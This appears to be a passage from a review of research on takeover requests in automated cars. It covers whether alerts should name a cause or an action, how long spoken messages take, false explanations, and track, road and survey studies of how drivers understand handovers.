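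A 2015 study by Koo and colleagues, often cited in favour of giving reasons, compared messages about why a car was acting, such as "obstacle ahead", with messages about how, such as "the car is braking". Wiehr and colleagues report that drivers preferred to hear why. Walch and colleagues draw on the same line of research to advise giving both in critical situations and only the reason in others. However, in a takeover the driver has to act, and this comparison did not test messages that tell her what to do, such as an instruction to brake.

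### Cause or action?

If an alert has room for only a few words, the manufacturer has to choose whether to tell the driver what is wrong or what to do.

The argument for stating an action is that it leaves the driver less to work out. A driver who hears "sharp bend" must still decide to slow down and steer, and one who hears "radar fault" may have no idea what to do about it. The results for the carpet and arrow support this, at least when the car has already detected whether the next lane is free. An instruction can also protect a driver who has misunderstood the situation. If the driver in the van example hears "stay in your lane" and obeys, she will avoid the van even if she still believes the alert was about the exit.

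She may not obey, though, because she wants to leave the motorway. An unexplained instruction that conflicts with her plans is easy to dismiss as a mistake. "Van in exit lane" gives her a reason to change her plan, and it stays useful if the situation changes. If a lorry ahead of her brakes suddenly, "stay in your lane" could become bad advice, but the van will still be in the exit lane.

A deeper objection to stating an action is that a car able to work out a safe path could arguably handle the situation itself. Radlmayr dropped an early design that would have shown drivers a safe corridor partly for this reason, and Colley and colleagues make the same point about detailed information in general. It is a good objection when the system has lost track of the road, as with missing lane markings or a failed camera. It is weaker when the car's sensors are working well but it has reached the end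 of its approved conditions, or when it has detected one important fact, such as a car in the blind spot, but lacks the information to plan a whole manoeuvre.

The better choice therefore depends on the cause. The wordings below are invented to illustrate this.

| What has happened | Stating the cause | Stating an action | Which is likely to help more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A van blocks the exit lane | "Van in exit lane" | "Stay in your lane" | The cause, because the driver has a reason to disobey |
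| A radar sensor has failed | "Radar fault" | "Drive manually, automation unavailable" | The action, because there is nothing to see and little to infer |
| The next bend is too sharp | "Sharp bend" | "Slow down" | Either, because each implies the other |
| A slow vehicle is ahead and a car is in the blind spot | "Slow vehicle ahead" | "Brake, left lane occupied" | The action, because the driver can see the slow vehicle but not the car |

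The last example gives both a reason and an instruction. An alert can often include both in a few words, so the driver doesn't have to trust a command given without a reason. No experiment described here compared stating the cause, stating the action and stating both in situations where drivers were likely to misread the cause.

### How long the driver has to listen

Longer spoken alerts take more time to play, and the car travels farther before they finish. The next table assumes a speaking rate of 150 words a minute and a car travelling at 110 km/h.

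| Spoken message | Words | Time | Distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Take over" | 2 | 0.8 s | 24 m |
| "Stopped van in exit lane, take over" | 7 | 2.8 s | 86 m |
| The longest message from Colley and colleagues, with the request, the roadworks, their distance and the speed limit | 16 | 6.4 s | 196 m |
| The explanation from Wiehr and colleagues about an erratic car, in its English version | 35 | 14 s | 428 m |

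In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft, the car issued its request seven seconds before a collision. Radlmayr also gave drivers seven seconds. The 16-word message would take up nearly all of that time, and the 35-word one would not finish before the collision. Wiehr and colleagues allowed 15 seconds, so even then an explanation that began at the beep would have ended about a second before the roadworks.

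Drivers can look up and take the wheel while they listen, so a three-second message doesn't necessarily delay them by three seconds. But Colley and colleagues describe an experiment by Kutchek and Jeon in which a few participants waited for the warning sound to finish before they took over, which led to a crash in the simulator. A sentence gives people more reason to wait than a tone does, because the important word may come last. "Van in exit lane" is safer than "please take over control because the exit lane ahead is blocked by a van", even for a driver who would listen to the whole of either message.

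One way round the problem is to use sound and vibration to get the driver's attention quickly and pictures or speech to convey meaning, as Eriksson and colleagues recommend. The driver can then start moving when she hears the tone and take in a symbol as she looks up. Colley and colleagues go further and would use sound only to alert the driver, since they found no significant benefit from speech. However, their viewers were already looking at the screen. Speech might still help a driver who is reading an email, because she may hear the word "van" before she looks towards the windscreen.

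Research on other automated systems also suggests that, when time is short, the system's reasoning should be the first thing left out. Chen and colleagues divide what a system can communicate into its plan, its reasoning and the outcome it expects. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) summarises research in which people under time pressure trusted a system more when it gave all three, but had better situation awareness and performed better when it left out the reasoning. The design that users prefer in a survey could therefore be worse to drive with.

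### Leaving the explanation until the driver asks

Taylor and colleagues tried a compromise in a simulator where a small humanoid robot on the dashboard spoke to the driver. In the first drive, the robot announced what was happening or what the driver should do, and then explained why. In the second, it gave only the announcement, and the driver could say "more information" up to twice for each event.

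The 30 participants found the second version more natural and quicker to respond, though takeover times were almost the same in both. Some of the second version's advantage may come from the order of the drives. Everyone drove with the full explanations first, so by the second drive they had practised and knew what sort of explanation to expect.

People made little use of the option to ask for more information. Nine of the 30 never used it, and only three used it at all five events. The short message may have been enough. But the option is a poor safeguard against misattribution, because the driver steering confidently towards the van wouldn't think to ask.

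### When a true message hides a second hazard

An alert can name a correct cause and still leave out the most important hazard. Walch and colleagues included such alerts in their experiment, although they didn't set out to study them. The alert mentioned only fog, but in some trials a broken-down car stood 50 metres inside the fog, and in others there was a sharp bend. The bend became visible from about 30 metres away, which at 80 km/h leaves 1.4 seconds before the car reaches it.

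The braking figures give no sign that drivers took "fog" as the whole explanation and were slower to prepare for anything else. When there was a broken-down car, 17 of 30 drivers braked within ten seconds of the fog alert, compared with 16 of 30 who had a plain request six seconds before the fog. For the bend, the numbers were 19 and 17. The comparison is rough because the ten seconds began at the first warning in each case. Fog also calls for caution in itself, and drivers could recognise the broken-down car from 190 metres, before the warnings began. A named cause that seems harmless, such as the end of an approved road, might be more likely to make drivers less alert.

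Two other experiments hint that specific information narrows attention. About 70 metres after the request, when the left lane was occupied, Eriksson and colleagues' drivers turned their heads less with the arrow than with vibration alone. They may have had less need to check the lane, or the arrow may have held their gaze. Their decisions were still better overall with the arrow. In the button-pressing task, people who knew which action to expect took 787 milliseconds to deal with the interruption, compared with 756 for those who didn't. Preparing for one thing made them slower at another, though a delay of 31 milliseconds would rarely matter on a road.

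Berger and colleagues recommend that cars block incoming calls and mute music during a takeover. This would protect the benefit of an informative alert from those distractions, but not from a second hazard on the road.

### When the car gives the wrong reason

A car that can't cope with a situation may also fail to identify the problem. If dirt on a camera makes the road look grey, the software could report fog to the driver when there is none.

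Taylor and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their robot told half the drivers only true things, while one piece of information in three was false for the other half. Drivers with the unreliable robot took an average of 2.45 seconds to switch off the automation after the spoken request ended, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others (p = 0.037). At 110 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the extra time.

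The delay may have come from drivers checking the robot's statements against the road, which would be sensible, or from a general loss of confidence in it, so it doesn't show that anyone acted on a false reason. The study can't distinguish these causes because it reports averages over all the events. Drivers ignored nine of the 240 requests. When explanations were available only on demand, drivers with the unreliable robot complied less often than those with the reliable one, so false reasons can apparently discredit a genuine request.

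Research on other tasks suggests the opposite danger, that people will believe a detailed explanation when they shouldn't. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment on target recognition by Entin and Entin, in which fuller information from an automated assistant produced the best performance when the assistant was reliable and the worst when it wasn't. But they also cite a 2008 study by Seong and Bisantz in which more openness reduced the harm from an unreliable system. The results may differ because of whether the extra information let people catch the error. A driver can see that "fog" is the wrong explanation on a clear day, but not that "exit ahead" is wrong beside a real exit sign.

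Naming the cause in an alert can reduce mistakes overall while misleading some drivers who would have understood a plain alert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 drivers approach an exit blocked by a van, and 30 of them assume a routine exit after a plain alert. If the alert instead names the cause, it does so correctly for 80 drivers and wrongly, as a routine exit, for the other 20. If all the drivers believe it, mistakes fall from 30 to 20, but about 14 of those 20 drivers would have worked out the real cause from a plain alert.

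The car could reduce mistakes by giving a plain alert when its evidence for a cause is weak. If it did so in 15 of the 20 wrong cases, five drivers would still receive a false cause and about 4.5 of the other 15 would misread the plain alert, making between nine and ten mistakes in total. In this example, withholding doubtful causes prevents as many errors as naming causes does. Drivers would also need to recognise the alert as meaning "cause unknown", since they could still take a plain chime to mean an exit.

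The experiments offer no comparable evidence for alerts that tell the driver what to do. Eriksson and colleagues showed only correct carpets and arrows, and they leave the effect of incorrect advice to future research. Incorrect advice could do harm faster than a wrong explanation, because a driver who hears the wrong cause still has to choose a manoeuvre and may notice the mistake as she does so, whereas a green arrow into an occupied lane points the driver towards a collision.

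### Explanations from language models

Language models could describe many more situations than a fixed list of symbols can. *X-Blocks* (2026) describes systems such as ADAPT and DriveGPT4, which turn road video into written accounts of what a car is doing and why. Researchers have put less effort into studying how human drivers explain their own decisions, although such studies might show which details people mention.

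In *What's Happening* (2025), a language model answered passengers' questions about an automated car's behaviour, and their trust rose by more than 30% in ordinary surroundings. Passengers don't have to take the wheel, so this is only weak evidence about handovers. More trust is also not clearly an improvement unless the explanations are right, and a fluent wrong answer may be harder to doubt than a badly chosen symbol.

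A model that works only from video has much the same evidence as a driver who has just looked up. If a radar sensor fails near an exit, the video shows a normal road and an exit sign, so the most plausible explanation for the request to take over is the exit, which is wrong. To do better than the driver, the model would need the system's own record of what triggered the request. But if that record is available, a short fixed message such as "sensor fault, drive manually" could convey the same thing in less time.

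## Track and road studies with a hidden human driver

Drivers in a simulator know that misreading an alert can't hurt them. Studies in real cars are difficult for a different reason, because few automated cars exist and nobody can make them fail on demand. Researchers often solve this by hiding a person who drives the car while the participant treats it as automated. These hidden-driver studies are also called Wizard-of-Oz studies, after the man behind the curtain in the story.

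### How to fake an automated car

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, used a Volvo with a second steering wheel and set of pedals hidden in the back. Participants pressed two buttons on the front steering wheel to hand control to the hidden driver, and pressed them again to take it back. Bazilinskyy and colleagues instead seated participants in the back of a Renault, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the view through the windscreen, while a professional drove from the front.

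Participants in these studies feel a real car move, and on public roads they meet unscripted traffic, so they may respond differently than they would in a simulator. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a road study in which drivers responded to takeover requests faster than simulator drivers did.

Researchers give up some control in return. They can't repeat the same traffic for each participant, and experimenters don't all run sessions the same way. In the Dutch study, four experimenters took turns, and one issued non-urgent requests more often than the others. Researchers also have to sit in the car, which may make participants behave better than they would alone.

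Researchers cannot ethically put an obstacle in front of a participant on a public road, so they stage dangerous events with soft objects on empty test tracks. This makes misattribution hard to study, because a track usually has few of the many things that a driver on a public road could blame for a takeover request.

### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

The most striking results come from three experiments on a test track near Gothenburg, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). The participants were 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel for 30 minutes while the car followed another at up to 70 km/h. Special software did most of the driving, with a safety driver in the back. The hidden human was a researcher who watched the participant's eyes on video and triggered the attention reminders by hand.

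The car drove very reliably, but at Level 2, so participants had to supervise it throughout. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. That left the participant about three seconds, or 60 metres, to avoid it. The object had been briefly visible from a bend several seconds earlier.

In the first experiment, the 30 participants received only brief instructions and no attention reminders, and the car braked for the object by itself. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One looked at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the object appeared. Only one participant steered before the car braked, but the researchers had told everyone to keep their hands off the wheel.

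In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor warned the driver.

| Preparation | Object | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
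| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed, and the groups did not differ significantly. The reminders worked as intended, and all 21 were looking at the object when they hit it. During a half-hour training session, usually held between a day and two weeks before the drive, instructors had told drivers that the system did not detect objects on the road and explained a scenario in which they would have to brake or steer around one.

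### Why they waited

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) went back to the videos of the 76 drivers and timed each reaction. They compared the 46 drivers who had reported high trust that the car would handle the event with the 26 who had reported low trust. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group.

High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time, a median of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object. But the high-trust drivers didn't steer until 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, that is 21 and 37 metres away. A third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel.

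Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay by what each driver expected to see. An obstacle appears to grow as a car approaches it, and someone who is driving takes rapid growth as a signal to act. But a driver who expects the car to brake also expects the obstacle to keep growing for a while, so the same view doesn't yet seem wrong to her. She realises her mistake only when the car fails to brake, when she may have little time left.

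The first experiment gives an idea of how little. There, the car started to brake two seconds before impact, when it was 39 metres from the object, and slowed by at most 5.5 m/s². The distance needed to stop at that rate is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

d = v² ÷ 2a = (19.4 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 5.5 m/s²) ≈ 34 m

A driver who waited to see whether the car would brake at that point would have had about a quarter of a second to start braking equally hard herself. After that, she would have had to brake harder or steer. The drivers who crashed had never seen the car brake for an obstacle, so they can't have been waiting for that exact moment, but anyone who waits for automation to act faces the same problem.

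The interviews support this account. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act. One had been about to steer but thought the car would go around the bag. However, the drivers rated their trust and gave their reasons after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may cite trust as an excuse. Also, 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object, so high trust didn't make a crash inevitable.

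An earlier failure didn't make drivers wary enough either. In the group of 16, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before it reached the bag. Six drivers let it drift and five hit the bag, but Victor and colleagues don't report how many did both.

These drivers received no request to take over, and they misread its absence and the car's steady progress as signs that the automation was working well enough. Attention reminders can't correct that belief, because a driver can obey every one of them and still expect the car to steer.

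### The same hazard after a takeover request

In 2021, Pipkorn and her colleagues predicted that drivers would respond earlier if the car alerted them before the event. The 2022 study tested this on 48 other Volvo employees, using the same kind of swerve with an inflatable car as the obstacle. Thirty-three rode in a simulated Level 3 car and could read or use a phone. The other 15 steered while adaptive cruise control managed their speed.

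The Level 3 drivers heard a tone and saw the words "Autopilot ending" either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. The message gave no reason. After they switched off the automation, a voice told them to drive.

| | Request at 18 seconds | Request at 9 seconds | Cruise control, no request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drivers | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Reported seeing the obstacle before the car in front swerved | 12 | 6 | 15 |
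| Said they had understood that they must act | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| Average time before the obstacle at which they began to steer | 3.2 s | 2.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Crashed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fairest comparison is with the 30 trained Level 2 drivers who met the inflatable car in the earlier study. Eight of them crashed, while all 33 Level 3 drivers in 2022 steered around it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.002). This also helps answer the objection that people crashed in the earlier study because they knew a soft object on a test track couldn't hurt them, since the drivers in 2022 could have reasoned the same way.

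The researchers did not randomly assign drivers to the two studies, so other differences may have contributed. Zero crashes among 33 drivers is also compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 9%.

Eleven of the 17 drivers who received the late request did not report seeing the obstacle before the car in front swerved. They had taken over without knowing what lay ahead and still avoided it. A request that gives no reason can therefore be very useful, because it makes clear who is driving.

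The cruise-control drivers complicate this because they did equally well without a request. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that these drivers were already steering and had no reason to expect the car to steer around anything. Both groups knew it was up to them to act. A request is one way to make that clear to a driver who has been reading.

It was enough here because the obstacle came into view in time and the right response was obvious. The track had no exit sign or fog to suggest another explanation. The driver in the van example would also learn from "Autopilot ending" that she had to drive, but she would then drive towards the van. The experiment can't show how often people make that kind of mistake, because the researchers didn't ask anyone why they thought the car had handed back control.

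An early request can also help drivers find the cause themselves. Drivers took an average of 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation after the early request and 4.4 seconds after the late one, which left them most of the extra nine seconds to look around. With the early request, twice as many drivers spotted the obstacle in advance, and some braked as a precaution. When the car can foresee a hazard, more time may partly make up for a missing explanation.

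Some drivers need that time just to get ready. Three in the early group took ten seconds or more to switch off the automation. One had both feet on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook, and two had trouble with the buttons. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three would probably have responded too late, or even crashed, if they had been in the other group. The clean record of the nine-second request is therefore partly due to which drivers happened to receive it.

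The study also suggests putting a trigger cue on the instrument display. Most of the drivers (26 of 33) looked there first, on average about 0.8 seconds after the request. They looked at the road ahead only after about three seconds, and six had not done so before switching off the automation. Most drivers would therefore see a symbol for the cause on the display before they saw the road. That could help a driver who would otherwise blame the first thing she saw through the windscreen, but it could also keep her eyes off the road for longer.

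### Requests with nothing to see

A driver who looks up after a request to take over and sees an ordinary road may decide that the car has made a mistake. *Automated driving*, which describes a track study by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, defines a "false alarm" as a request to take over when there is no danger. To the driver, this looks the same as a genuine request with an invisible cause, such as a failed sensor or a limit that exists only on a map. DEKRA ran the study with Dresden University of Technology and tested 36 participants. According to TU Dresden (2022), the study compared one false alarm with three situations in which the car should have issued a request but didn't.

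The partners then tested whether stating the cause makes a difference. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a 40-minute drive on the company's track by 49 people aged 18 to 56, none of whom had used highly automated driving before. They answered emails, read or did something else of their choice. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat behind a half-height partition and controlled the car with a joystick.

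After several uneventful laps, some participants received a request with no apparent cause. The others received one with the words "sensor malfunction" on the display. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly towards the oncoming lane without warning.

The label made little measurable difference. After either request, participants spent about ten percentage points more of their time watching the road and the controls. With the unexplained request, the share rose from 35% to around 44% over a ten-minute period. Trust in the automation fell overall, but the drop did not differ significantly between groups, and heart-rate measurements barely differed.

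Even so, the two groups may have understood the situation differently. A driver who has just read that a sensor failed has good reason to watch the car once the automation is back on, but one who was given no reason may watch just as closely because she is still trying to work out what happened. DEKRA doesn't report asking participants what they thought had caused the request, and it doesn't compare the two groups' takeover times. "Sensor malfunction" also gives a driver little to act on, so a cue such as "van in exit lane" might help more.

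Participants coped much better with a request than with the silent drift. When the car alerted them, they put their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average. During the drift, nobody took control both safely and in time. Six people took over a little late but kept the car from completely leaving its lane, and 40 reacted too late or not at all.

These counts add up to 46, and DEKRA doesn't account for the other three participants. If all three had also recovered late, the total would be nine of 49, or 18%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them. The company also mentions four people who never tried to take control, but doesn't say when in the drive this happened.

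The extra watching after the first request was therefore not enough to protect people from the drift. They still looked elsewhere more than half the time, as Level 3 allows. In the Gothenburg experiments, ten of 16 supervising drivers corrected a similar drift. The events and cars differed, but the contrast fits the principle that a Level 3 system must detect its own failures, because its driver may not be looking.

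### Counting errors on a Gothenburg road

Researchers can detect mode confusion with questionnaires, but in road studies they can also watch it happen. Kim and colleagues had 16 people, none from the car industry, drive for about 45 minutes on a city highway with speed limits of up to 80 km/h. The drivers used Level 2 assistance themselves, and a hidden driver took over whenever they switched on Level 3. The car issued four takeover requests in each direction, on stretches the researchers had chosen in advance.

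| What drivers did | Times | Drivers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to switch on Level 3 where it wasn't available | 19 | 15, or 4 |
| Took their hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Were unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

The paper puts the number of drivers who tried to switch on Level 3 too soon at 15 in its results table but at four in its text. It also describes drivers trying repeatedly, which fits 19 attempts by four people better than 19 attempts by 15. The display didn't show why an attempt had failed. One driver guessed that the system might not work on smaller roads, but admitted to being unsure how it worked.

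The three drivers who had switched off Level 2 with a pedal couldn't tell why it had gone off either. They were confused about the cause, although the car hadn't asked anyone to take over. A short message such as "off: brake pedal pressed" would have shown them the reason. Kim and colleagues suggest that displays should explain drivers' repeated errors this way.

The three drivers who were unsure of their mode understood that they had to take over, but afterwards they didn't know how much the car was still doing. Two had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but they were driving manually. Three of the 16 drivers were unsure after their first request, and none were after any of the roughly 112 later requests, so people seem to learn this quickly.

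### What the Dutch assessors made of unexplained requests

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied eight driving assessors who train examiners for the Dutch driving-test authority. The assessors spent an average of 73 minutes in traffic, mostly on congested motorways, and said aloud what they were thinking. In total, they received 54 non-urgent requests to take control and 34 urgent ones, four of which escalated from non-urgent requests. They also took control 43 times without a request, often because they thought the car was holding up other traffic.

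The analysis sorted their remarks into five themes:

- checking the surroundings at once;
- understanding the cause of the request;
- stepping in early to keep traffic moving;
- staying engaged as a supervisor;
- handling the controls and knowing the current mode.

The second theme, "causal understanding", bears directly on misattribution because it covers the assessors' guesses that a motorcyclist or traffic lights had triggered a request. As in the Volvo study, people took over without being given a reason and were left to work it out for themselves. The assessor who had ruled out the speed limit as the cause said he had to take over anyway, "so fine". Another pressed the buttons almost automatically when the screen turned red, before he felt quite ready.

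The theme's reliability depends partly on who did the coding. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, identified the themes and selected the quotations. The researchers asked it for "human requirements during transitions of control", so the idea that drivers *require* an explanation comes partly from the question. The quotations under this theme come from three of the eight assessors. The researchers also had to discard one of the model's quotations because it concerned the experimenter.

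As a check, the researchers gave the same instructions to three other models and found that the results largely overlapped, though less for this theme than for some of the others. One model listed a need to understand why a request happens, another listed a broader need for transparency and predictability, and the third listed no theme about causes. No human coder analysed the transcripts independently.

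The set-up limits the findings further. The assessors knew from the start that a person was driving, so any confusion may have been about what the experimenter was doing. Their steering wheel copied the movements of the real one but didn't steer the car, so a wrong guess couldn't change the car's path. Unlike many ordinary drivers, they also kept watching the road while the automation was on, which one of them put down to professional habit. Drivers who had been reading would have had less information to base a guess on.

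### Which of these studies asked about the cause?

Only the two road studies recorded what drivers were thinking as they drove, and neither tested whether drivers correctly identified the cause of a request.

| Study | People | Time in the car | Takeover requests per person | Evidence about the cause that drivers assumed |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues | 106 | 30 minutes | None | None, but drivers explained why they had not acted |
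| Pipkorn and colleagues | 48 | 30 minutes | One for 33 people, after practice | None |
| DEKRA | 49 | 40 minutes | One | None reported |
| Kim and colleagues | 16 | About 45 minutes | About eight | Remarks and interviews, mostly about modes |
| Bazilinskyy and colleagues | 8 | 73 minutes on average | About 11 | Remarks by three people |

The samples are small and narrow. Two thirds of the 227 participants worked for Volvo Cars, and the eight assessors were experts. These people may well understand cars better than most drivers, but 21 of the Volvo employees still crashed.

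Short drives are a more serious weakness for this question. Someone who assumes that a request means "exit" has usually learned to do so from months of requests that did mean "exit". A participant who receives her first request on a test track has not learned a routine explanation, so these studies may miss the kind of misattribution that experience makes more likely.

The lack of direct evidence would be easier to fix. Pipkorn and colleagues asked participants straight after the event whether they had seen the obstacle in advance and whether they had realised they must act. They could also have asked what participants thought had caused the request. On the Gothenburg road, the researchers knew where each request would come, so they could have checked the answers against the real cause.

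With 16 drivers, even that would have given only a rough estimate. If five of them had named the wrong cause at their first request, the true rate could have been anywhere from 11% to 59%.

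## What drivers believe: surveys, interviews and manufacturers' tests

The largest of the road and track studies had about a hundred drivers, enough to show that a mistaken belief exists but only roughly how common it is. Online surveys reach many more people, but most cover who is in control of the car or what equipment it has. A driver can answer such questions correctly and still misread why the car has handed back control.

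### Who is in control now?

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, mostly in the United States and Britain. About half had used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead, and a third had used lane keeping assistance. Respondents imagined being in a Level 2 or Level 3 car and braking, turning the steering wheel or pressing the accelerator. For Level 3, they also imagined a takeover request. For each event, they chose whether the driver or the car would mainly control speed, distance and steering afterwards.

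| Event | Driver controls speed | Driver controls distance | Driver steers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Braking, Level 2 | 87% | 85% | 77% |
| Braking, Level 3 | 83% | 74% | 52% |
| Turning the wheel, Level 2 | 46% | 47% | 94% |
| Turning the wheel, Level 3 | 43% | 43% | 85% |
| Accelerating, Level 2 | 86% | 73% | 44% |
| Accelerating, Level 3 | 82% | 67% | 41% |
| Takeover request, Level 3 | about 90% or more | about 90% or more | about 90% or more |

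Most people expected to take over whichever task they had just interfered with, such as managing the speed after braking or steering after turning the wheel. They split almost evenly over whether turning the wheel also switches off speed control, and over who steers after the driver accelerates. Yet fewer than 3% of the answers were "I don't know".

Kim and colleagues compared the Level 2 answers with the manuals of cars from nine brands. All nine cars keep controlling speed and distance after the driver turns the wheel, so about half the respondents were wrong about that. Turning the wheel switches off steering assistance in only five of the nine, and pressing the accelerator suspends speed control in about half. On these points, an answer that is wrong for most cars may have been right for the respondent's own. The word "mainly" in the question also makes some answers hard to judge, because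 a driver whose lane keeping only nudges the wheel could fairly say that she was doing the steering while the system was on.

These percentages also mix harmless errors with dangerous ones. A driver who wrongly thinks the car has stopped controlling its speed will probably use the pedals, but one who wrongly thinks it is still steering may let it leave the lane. After braking in a Level 2 car, 23% expected the car to keep steering, although braking switches off the steering assistance in five of the nine brands. Nobody in the survey had to act on their answer, but on the road some of these people would feel the wheel go slack and correct the mistake in time.

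The takeover request produced the clearest answers. At least nine in ten respondents thought the driver would control everything, and 95% would put their hands on the wheel. But the scenario read "The car asks you to take over control of the car", which nearly states the answer, while a chime on a motorway gives no such instruction. The survey also didn't cover the reason for the request. The driver who mistakes the warning about a broken-down van for an exit alert could have answered every part correctly, because she knows that she has to drive.

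### What Ford's test drivers believed

Ford questioned people who had just driven the car. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, published in February 2026, describes confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019. Ford gave them to NHTSA, which began investigating BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, after fatal crashes in 2024. The public copies are redacted, but the newspaper reviewed hundreds of unredacted pages.

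In June 2018, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' equivalent system, along a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan. If Super Cruise lets the car drift out of its lane, the driver has to steer it back, but one in four participants believed the system would do so. Eighty percent missed the first signal to retake the wheel, a flashing green light, though they noticed later warnings.

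The following year, Ford sent drivers along Highway 101 in California to try its own system, still in development. Of these drivers, 60% wrongly believed the car would correct a drift, and more than half failed to press the right button for adaptive cruise control. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take the wheel, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

One in four here means only ten of 40 people. Even if the 40 had been a random sample of drivers, the true share could have been as low as 13% or as high as 41%. The newspaper doesn't report how many people took part in 2019. The two figures also can't show that Ford's system was more confusing, because the cars, roads and drivers all differed.

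The belief about drifting is worrying because it gives a driver a reason to wait, and some drivers on the Gothenburg test track did let their car drift. But it concerns who is responsible for correcting a drift, and a driver can hold it without misreading a takeover request. The green light raises a different problem, because a driver who hasn't noticed a signal can't have misread its cause. The 10% who didn't respond in 2019 could include people who missed the prompts, people who misunderstood them and people who were waiting for the car to act.

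General Motors told The Wall Street Journal that the 2018 study doesn't reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving. Ford says it refined the dashboard graphics and messages before it launched BlueCruise in 2021, and that it has seen no signs of confusion since, in its research or in customer feedback. It adds that in tests before the launch, nearly all novices understood the system's "critical components" after a single drive.

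Drivers could plausibly learn quickly, since those on the Gothenburg road soon stopped confusing modes after takeover requests. However, a single drive teaches people mainly about the events that happen in it. Ford doesn't specify in its statement which components it considers critical, or whether drivers still understood them a month later.

Drivers' reports after a crash may also conflict with the car's data. In May 2025, a Ford pickup sped up on an exit ramp near Toledo, Ohio, hit a guardrail and rolled over. The driver's wife, a Ford engineer, told the company that he had tapped the brakes, and he blamed a cruise-control malfunction in a court filing. Ford says its data show that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control was active in the last 20 seconds and that he had pressed the accelerator fully. If Ford is right, he sincerely named the wrong cause, and an interviewer without the data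 could not have known.

### Do owners know what their cars have?

Drivers need to know that their car has a system before they can understand its limits. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 people in the United States who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later. They chose models that have both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue. They asked respondents whether their car had each system and how confident they were in their answers.

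| | Adaptive cruise control | Lane keeping assistance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongly said their car lacked it | 17.1% | 29.4% |
| Were very or fully confident in their answer | 73.4% | 77.5% |

People were wrong more often about lane keeping, but slightly more confident. Owners of newer cars were right more often. About 61% of people with a 2021 model knew their car had lane keeping, compared with more than 90% of people with a 2025 model.

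Every car had both systems, so the survey couldn't detect drivers who believe their car has a system it lacks, which is a more dangerous mistake than overlooking one it has. The survey also counted lucky guesses of "yes" as correct. If everyone who didn't know had guessed with even odds, as many people would have been right about cruise control by luck as were wrong (17%). The high confidence ratings suggest that most people weren't guessing blindly.

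The reasons owners gave are more useful than the totals. Owners who were confident and right most often said they had used the system, and many also mentioned the manual, an explanation from the dealer or clear feedback from the car. Owners who were unsure and wrong were especially likely never to have tried the system or to have received no information about it. Some who were right still had doubts because the system's name was confusing. Mohammad and colleagues can't tell from these answers whether trying a system teaches people about it or whether people who already know about it are more likely to try it.

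Neither system makes Level 3 takeover requests, so the survey provides little direct evidence about handovers. But an owner who doesn't know that her car has lane keeping might feel the wheel move by itself and mistakenly suspect a fault before any alert sounds.

### What drivers expect to see

Even a driver who knows the equipment may fit new information to an old idea. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception’s Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, compares four studies that approached drivers in different ways:

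- an online survey about how people used driving automation in Germany, Spain, China and the United States;
- a study that followed people in everyday driving and then interviewed them in depth;
- a road study with a hidden driver, simulating Level 2 and Level 4, with interviews before and after;
- a similar road study simulating Level 2 and Level 3, with interviews afterwards.

From these, Novakazi built a model of how perception shapes a driver's mental model. It draws on the psychological idea of a "perceptual set", a readiness to perceive things in a certain way because of experience, belief and context. What people expect partly determines which details they take in and which they ignore. On this account, the driver near her exit might notice the exit sign sooner than the van because she was already thinking about leaving the motorway. Applying the model to the van is an inference, but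 it suggests why an accurate display might not be enough to correct her.

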